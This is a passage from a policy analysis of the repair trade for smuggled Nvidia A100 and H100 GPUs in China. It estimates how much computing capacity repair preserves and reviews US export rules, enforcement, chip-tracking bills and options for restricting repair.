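The Reuters figures are from July 2025, when smugglers were delivering large numbers of B200s. New GPUs may not need repair for years, so the repairs in 2025 mostly reflect GPUs that arrived earlier. A surge in smuggling might not increase repairs until two or three years later.

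Extrapolating to the whole trade depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. TechRadar's assumption leads to 72,000 repairs a year, which imply 1.8 million GPUs at a 4% failure rate, 800,000 at 9% and 240,000 at 30%. The 9% estimate is close to the 901,000 restricted GPUs that may have reached China, but the match is an accident of the chosen inputs and is not evidence that the method works.

The H100 repairs are still good evidence that smuggled GPUs are in use in China, but they can't show how many there are.

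### Why does computing power matter?

An A100 performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. A B200 counts as about 2.5. Repairing 1,000 A100s therefore preserves as much capacity as repairing about 130 B200s.

Smugglers have moved to more powerful GPUs. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the average smuggled GPU was equivalent to 0.9 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the GPUs smuggled in 2024 were from the Hopper generation and the rest were A100s, while those smuggled in 2025 were split about evenly between Hopper and Blackwell.

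| Generation | Share of smuggled GPUs | Share of smuggled capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 6% | 1% |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 62% | 44% |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 31% | 55% |

The known repair trade deals mainly with H100s and A100s. These two generations made up nearly all smuggled capacity at the end of 2024, but less than half by the end of 2025. No public evidence shows that any Chinese workshop repairs Blackwell GPUs. If none does, and workshops fix 80% of the failures in the older generations, a 9% annual failure rate would leave 89% of all smuggled GPUs working after three years, but only 85% of the capacity. Without any repair, both figures would be 76%.

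Older GPUs will make up a shrinking share of smuggled capacity as long as newer ones keep arriving, so repair will keep less and less of that capacity working unless workshops learn to fix Blackwell servers.

Repairing A100s preserves almost no smuggled capacity, but it preserves more legal capacity. Chinese companies lawfully bought 198,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, which together amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the capacity of the smuggled A100s.

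H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of usefulness, as ChinaTalk points out, because they ignore memory. An 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as a standard H100 and about 60% of the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often limits how fast trained models run, so for a company that runs them, a repaired A100 may be worth closer to two-thirds of an H100 than to one-third.

### Should repair change the published estimates?

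Repairs are no reason to change the estimates of how many GPUs have arrived in China, because each repaired H100 arrived only once and was already counted.

An estimate of effective stock needs a deduction for failures and then a smaller addition for repair. By the end of 2026, the average unit of capacity smuggled in 2024 and 2025 will have been in China for about 1.7 years. Starting from Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, the model gives:

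| Permanent failures a year | Still working, no repair | Still working, 80% of all failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 620,000 | 650,000 |
| 9% | 570,000 | 640,000 |
| 30% | 400,000 | 600,000 |

The last column is too optimistic because repair capacity is limited. The trade had existed for about two years by late 2026. These estimates assume that half of its jobs were on smuggled GPUs, that 80% of repairs worked and that every repaired GPU counted as one H100. In that time, the two known firms alone could have restored about 7,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the total. A trade with a capacity of 28,800 GPUs a year could have restored 23,000, or 3.5%, and one with a capacity of 72,000 a year could have restored 58,000, or 9%.

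Even these figures assume that every workshop was busy all the time, so the lower ones are more likely. The highest also requires a failure rate of around 9% or more. At 4%, fewer than 58,000 H100-equivalents would have failed.

At the middle failure rate, the effective stock would therefore be about 6% to 13% below the published total, before subtracting GPUs in warehouses. At the high rate, it would be 30% to 40% below. Repair accounts for only a small part of the difference in either case, and ignoring both failures and repair would usually cause a smaller error than using the wrong estimate of arrivals. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, an increase of 30%.

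New arrivals have also added far more smuggled GPUs than repair has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered about 280,000 GPUs in 2025. Assuming again that half of repair jobs are on smuggled GPUs and 80% succeed, a repair trade with capacity for 28,800 jobs a year would save about 11,500 smuggled GPUs a year, roughly what smugglers delivered every two weeks in 2025.

Repair would matter more if smuggling slowed sharply. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If no more GPUs reached China and 466,000 smuggled ones were working, a 9% annual failure rate would leave about 297,000 after five years without repair, or about 344,000 if workshops saved 11,500 a year. Fixing 80% of all failures would leave 426,000, but would take about three times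 as many successful repairs a year.

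## Is the repair legal, and could governments restrict it?

Repairing restricted Nvidia GPUs was legal in China in July 2025, and the Chinese measures reported since then mainly concern imports. US law prohibits anyone, including a Chinese workshop, from servicing a GPU they know was exported in breach of US rules. The United States can enforce that ban against Nvidia but has little power over a workshop in Shenzhen.

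Congress is also considering bills to track AI chips after they are sold. These would mostly affect future exports and do little about the A100s and H100s already in China.

### What does Chinese law allow?

BNN Bloomberg says repair is not illegal in China but does not cite a particular law. The larger Shenzhen firm did advertise its test room on social media, so it probably didn't expect a police raid.

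Importing a GPU can be legal in China even if exporting it broke US rules. An importer can declare a server to Chinese customs and pay the duty even if the seller had no US license. China's trade statistics include many expensive servers that other countries did not record as exports to China, so importers probably declared at least some of the smuggled servers. Hiding a server from Chinese customs would be a separate offense, but mainly a problem for the importer.

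China tightened its import policy in 2026, when a customs freeze helped push up A100 prices, according to James. Such a freeze doesn't stop technicians from making repairs with transistors made in Guangdong, but it could cut off donor cards and loose processors from abroad. It is unclear whether the 2026 freeze covered those parts.

Official pressure to buy Chinese chips could also increase demand for repair. A company discouraged from buying new Nvidia GPUs has more reason to fix the ones it owns, and the government gains little if broken GPUs go unused.

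### The US ban on servicing smuggled GPUs

The tenth of the ten general prohibitions in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, is the most important for repairers. It appears in BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* and forbids people to sell, buy, store, use, transport "or otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item that they know someone has exported in violation of the rules. Section 764.2(e), in BIS's *Part 764*, repeats the ban and extends it to negotiations to arrange any of these activities. Another section of Part 764 applies the ban to people outside the United States.

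General Prohibition Ten applies to a repair only if US export rules cover the GPU and the repairer knows of a violation. The rules cover the A100 and H100 even though TSMC makes their processors in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology. "Knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. No lawful channel is known to have brought H100s to China, so a workshop there would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a violation.

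An A100 is different because its owner may have bought it legally before August 2022. If no violation has occurred since, General Prohibition Ten does not apply, and a workshop can repair the card with local parts without breaking any obvious US rule.

Reselling an A100 is legally riskier than repairing one, even if the GPU was lawfully imported. US license requirements also apply to transfers within China, so a sale between Chinese companies after the controls began may have been a violation. This risk affects firms that buy and refurbish used GPUs more than repairers, who return each GPU to its owner.

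BIS has interpreted General Prohibition Ten broadly. In May 2025, its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applied the rule to Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors. BIS argued that these chips had probably been developed or produced in violation of US controls, so using them could also be a violation. The Commerce Department said this applied "anywhere in the world", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). The law firm Reed Smith warned that anyone who serviced the chips without authorization also faced a significant enforcement risk.

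By the same reasoning, the owner of a smuggled H100 breaks US law every day it runs. Repair adds another violation, but the owner already faces legal risk.

Willful violations of US export rules can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to BIS. BIS can also impose civil fines and issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from dealing in goods covered by those rules.

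### What can Nvidia and others legally do?

| Who | Smuggled H100 in China | A100 bought lawfully in China | US power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Needs special permission to service it | Can replace some parts under RPL, or apply for a license | Strong |
| Server maker | Needs the same permission | Can replace some parts if it confirms that the original sale was authorized | Strong if it depends on US business |
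| Foreign parts supplier | Must not knowingly supply the repair | Can often send ordinary parts; needs a license or exception for GPUs and HBM | Varies |
| Shenzhen workshop | Must not knowingly repair it | Can generally repair it with local parts | Weak |

License Exception RPL, which covers servicing and replacement parts, does not authorize repairs to a smuggled H100. BIS states that no license exception overrides General Prohibition Ten, so Nvidia cannot use RPL to supply an H100 module as a replacement part for a smuggled server.

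Under section 764.5(g), Nvidia, like anyone else, could report a violation to BIS and request approval for work that would otherwise be illegal. The requester has to explain how the violation occurred, identify the people involved and describe how the item will be used. A smuggler's customer is unlikely to provide that information. Nvidia would also need a license to send a replacement GPU to China.

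Lawful owners may be able to send their GPUs abroad for repair instead. eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* also covers the return of goods sent abroad for servicing. For other countries in China's group, the original license holder must ship the repaired item back and its use must not have changed, but the text exempts China from both conditions. Read literally, the exception would let a Chinese company send a lawfully bought A100 to a repairer in Japan and get it back, as long as the repair didn't improve its performance. A Chinese customs freeze could still block its return.

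BIS has also become somewhat more willing to license replacements. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales covers the A100 and H100 too, since both are below its limits. An application to send a lawful owner a new A100 should therefore get case-by-case review if it meets the rule's other conditions. There is no sign that anyone has applied.

Large data centers face an additional rule on supercomputers. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a license to send certain chips, computers and components to China if the sender knows they will be used to repair or maintain a supercomputer. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse such licenses, and RPL does not apply.

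The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet. Roughly 1,500 to 3,000 H100s would reach that level, depending on the figures used. The Guizhou data center that Caijing described, with about 5,600 GPUs, would probably qualify if its servers are close enough together. Its operators could then have trouble legally importing even some chips that normally need no license.

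### Has anyone been prosecuted for a repair?

The best-known US prosecutions over Nvidia chips concern their shipment to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five cases against 14 defendants, and none of the charges it mentions involves repair, spare parts or warranty claims. A smaller case could exist, but repair has not been a prominent target.

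Prosecutors have good reason to concentrate on shipments, because a successful case against one smuggling network could affect far more hardware than a case against a workshop. The Supermicro case alone involves an alleged $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The entire repair trade would earn about $200 million a year if it handled 72,000 GPUs, the highest estimate based on the Reuters figures, and charged $2,800 for each. It probably earns much less.

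American rules are also hard to enforce against the workshops. Their staff, equipment and customers are in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. A denial order would have little effect on a small firm that buys its parts in Huaqiangbei, because its suppliers there have little reason to obey. A repairer with an American bank account or a technician who travels abroad would be easier to penalize.

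Companies with more to lose may pay closer attention to General Prohibition Ten. A denial order could badly hurt a large Chinese internet company that buys American software and raises money abroad, which helps explain why such companies rent GPUs from less visible owners. The prohibition may therefore affect who owns smuggled GPUs more than whether anyone repairs them.

Prosecutors can still reach foreigners involved in smuggling. EconoTimes reports that Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and is under home detention in New York. Prosecutors in Taiwan have separately charged nine people over a shipment of 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. If such cases reduce smuggling, repair workshops will lose some potential customers and donor cards.

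### Could tighter controls on parts stop repairs?

US controls can do little to restrict the parts that workshops replace most easily. Transistors, capacitors and fans are cheap, have many other uses and are often made in China. Requiring a license for every capacitor would burden thousands of ordinary manufacturers, and Chinese suppliers could still sell to repairers.

HBM is easier to control because only a few companies make it. But exporting it to China already requires a US license, and workshops probably can't replace individual stacks. Stricter HBM controls would hurt Huawei much more than H100 repairers.

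A more useful measure would be to control what happens to dead and rejected GPUs, some of which contain working packages. Nvidia could require its factories to destroy rejected modules and ask large customers to prove they have destroyed failed ones. The United States has more influence over Nvidia and its customers than over Shenzhen's markets.

RPL already has such a condition for replaced parts, and a wider rule could extend it to other discarded GPUs. That rule would not affect parts already in China, and some cards might still go missing on the way to a recycler. But it could reduce the supply of complete packages, which workshops cannot make themselves.

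BIS could also make RPL unavailable for advanced chips in China. It can suspend or revoke any license exception without notice, and it can make separate approval for replacement parts a condition of a new license. Smuggled GPUs do not qualify for RPL, so ending the exception would mainly hurt companies that bought H20s or H200s legally, and it would remove one advantage of buying lawfully.

### Checking serial numbers in warranty claims

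Each GPU has a serial number, so Nvidia or a server maker can compare a warranty claim with the original sale. A claim from a company in Malaysia for a GPU sold to a different company in Singapore might have an innocent explanation, but it would be a good reason to ask where the GPU had been running.

Such checks could make one form of replacement harder. Chow told GamersNexus that some suppliers give customers a working card and try to move the faulty one out. It isn't known whether these suppliers then claim replacements from Nvidia. If they do, a check on who bought each card and where it was used could expose them.

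CNAS proposes that BIS require companies to report exports of controlled AI chips and changes in their ownership. These records could help Nvidia recognize claims from anyone who shouldn't have the GPU. But records can be wrong or falsified, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that people tampered with serial-number labels before a government inspection.

Warranty checks would have little effect on older GPUs, because many of their warranties have expired. An H100 bought in 2025 could be under warranty until 2028, so the checks would matter most for newer smuggled GPUs. The checks would not prevent independent repair, and they could send more customers to the workshops.

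### How would location tracking work?

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether advanced chips have been diverted to places such as China. The methods the bill allows include facility inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

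In one version of the signal method, a trusted server sends a GPU a message and measures how long the GPU takes to return a reply signed with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the GPU is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a GPU that replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not be in Shenzhen.

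This method can show that a GPU is outside China, but a missing reply does not prove that it is in China. The GPU might be broken, in storage or offline, and investigators would still have to find out what had happened to it.

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025. Customers could choose to install it to see information about their GPUs, including location, but the owner of a smuggled GPU has no reason to do so. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, which has stronger security features than the A100 and H100. It is unclear how widely customers use the software now or whether it supports the older models.

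In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's mandatory tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

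### Where do the tracking bills stand?

The Chip Security Act had not become law as of early December 2026. Lawmakers were considering whether to include it and two other chip-security bills in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

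The tracking proposal has bipartisan support, and the Trump administration backed the general idea in July 2025. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His endorsement makes passage more likely, but the final text could still omit or change the tracking requirement.

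Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee the same day. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission makes it harder for opponents of a new law to argue that smuggling is too small a problem to need one.

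The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first tracking requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes this as too slow and notes that the department could choose inspections instead of signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. Advance notice would give a dishonest company time to prepare.

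BIS may be able to require proof of location without waiting for Congress by making it a condition of export licenses, as CNAS suggests. That option became more useful in November 2026, when the Commerce Department said it would require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. Several of these countries are known or suspected transit points for smuggled GPUs.

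### Would tracking affect GPUs already in China?

Tracking would have little direct effect on A100s and H100s already in China. The March version of the bill covers chips that companies export or transfer after the requirement begins. Its wording on transfers within a foreign country might cover the resale of an old A100 in Shenzhen, but US officials would have no practical way to make the seller comply.

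The quoted requirement is also designed to detect diversion, not to switch chips off, so an old H100 would keep running and a workshop could still repair it. If Nvidia offered tracking software for older models, lawful owners outside China could use it to show that their GPUs had not been smuggled. This might help investigators narrow down which ones had been.

Tracking could have larger indirect effects. If it reduced the number of new GPUs reaching China, it could increase demand for repair but also make donor cards scarcer.

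### Should governments try to restrict repair?

The main argument for restricting parts and service is that it shortens the life of smuggled hardware. Restrictions can also deter buyers, who risk being left with a dead GPU that Nvidia won't replace. A company choosing between a smuggled server and a slower but legal one may prefer the one with support.

Restricting repair further would have limited benefit, since repair has probably restored only 1% to 9% of the computing capacity smuggled through 2025. Even a perfectly enforced ban on repair would remove less computing power than successfully stopping new shipments. The case for restricting repair would be stronger if smuggling fell sharply.

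Enforcing limits on repair would also take investigators away from more productive work. An investigator who traces a shipment of several hundred servers can deny China far more computing capacity than one who closes a repair workshop. CNAS argued in 2025 that BIS, with a total budget of $191 million, had too little money for its growing responsibilities. The White House had requested $313 million for 2026.

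Restrictions may also help Chinese repairers gain skills. The workshops have customers partly because Nvidia cannot serve those customers, and further limits on foreign support would give Chinese firms more practice. But the firms already know how to fix many board faults, and practice won't get them new H100 packages. This is therefore a stronger objection to broad limits on service than to measures to destroy dead GPUs outside China.

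Another objection to restricting repair is that owners who can't repair Nvidia GPUs will buy Chinese chips, which would give Huawei more money and experience. This would hurt Nvidia. In the short run, though, a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's production more than a lack of customers does, so extra demand might raise Huawei's prices without increasing its output much.

The United States could instead allow some servicing in exchange for information, much as it did for Libya after lifting its embargo in 2004. BIS let companies service less sensitive equipment that might have reached Libya illegally if they reported, within 90 days of starting the work, what they knew about how it got there. More sensitive equipment required a license. BIS looked favorably on civilian uses but generally refused military and police ones. Companies involved in the original illegal export could not use the program.

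A similar program for H100s could help BIS identify the companies that diverted them. But the Libya program came after relations had improved, while the chip controls on China remain in force. Many Chinese owners would fear exposing their suppliers, and critics in Congress would object to Nvidia repairing smuggled GPUs. The program would probably attract few applicants unless it protected them from punishment.

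Whistleblowers are a more realistic source of information. CNAS recommends paying people who report export violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for its whistleblowers, who receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. A repair technician sees the serial numbers of many smuggled GPUs, and Nvidia could use those numbers to trace the original buyers. Sharing them would put the technician at serious personal risk, but a single list could help investigators more than closing the workshop would.
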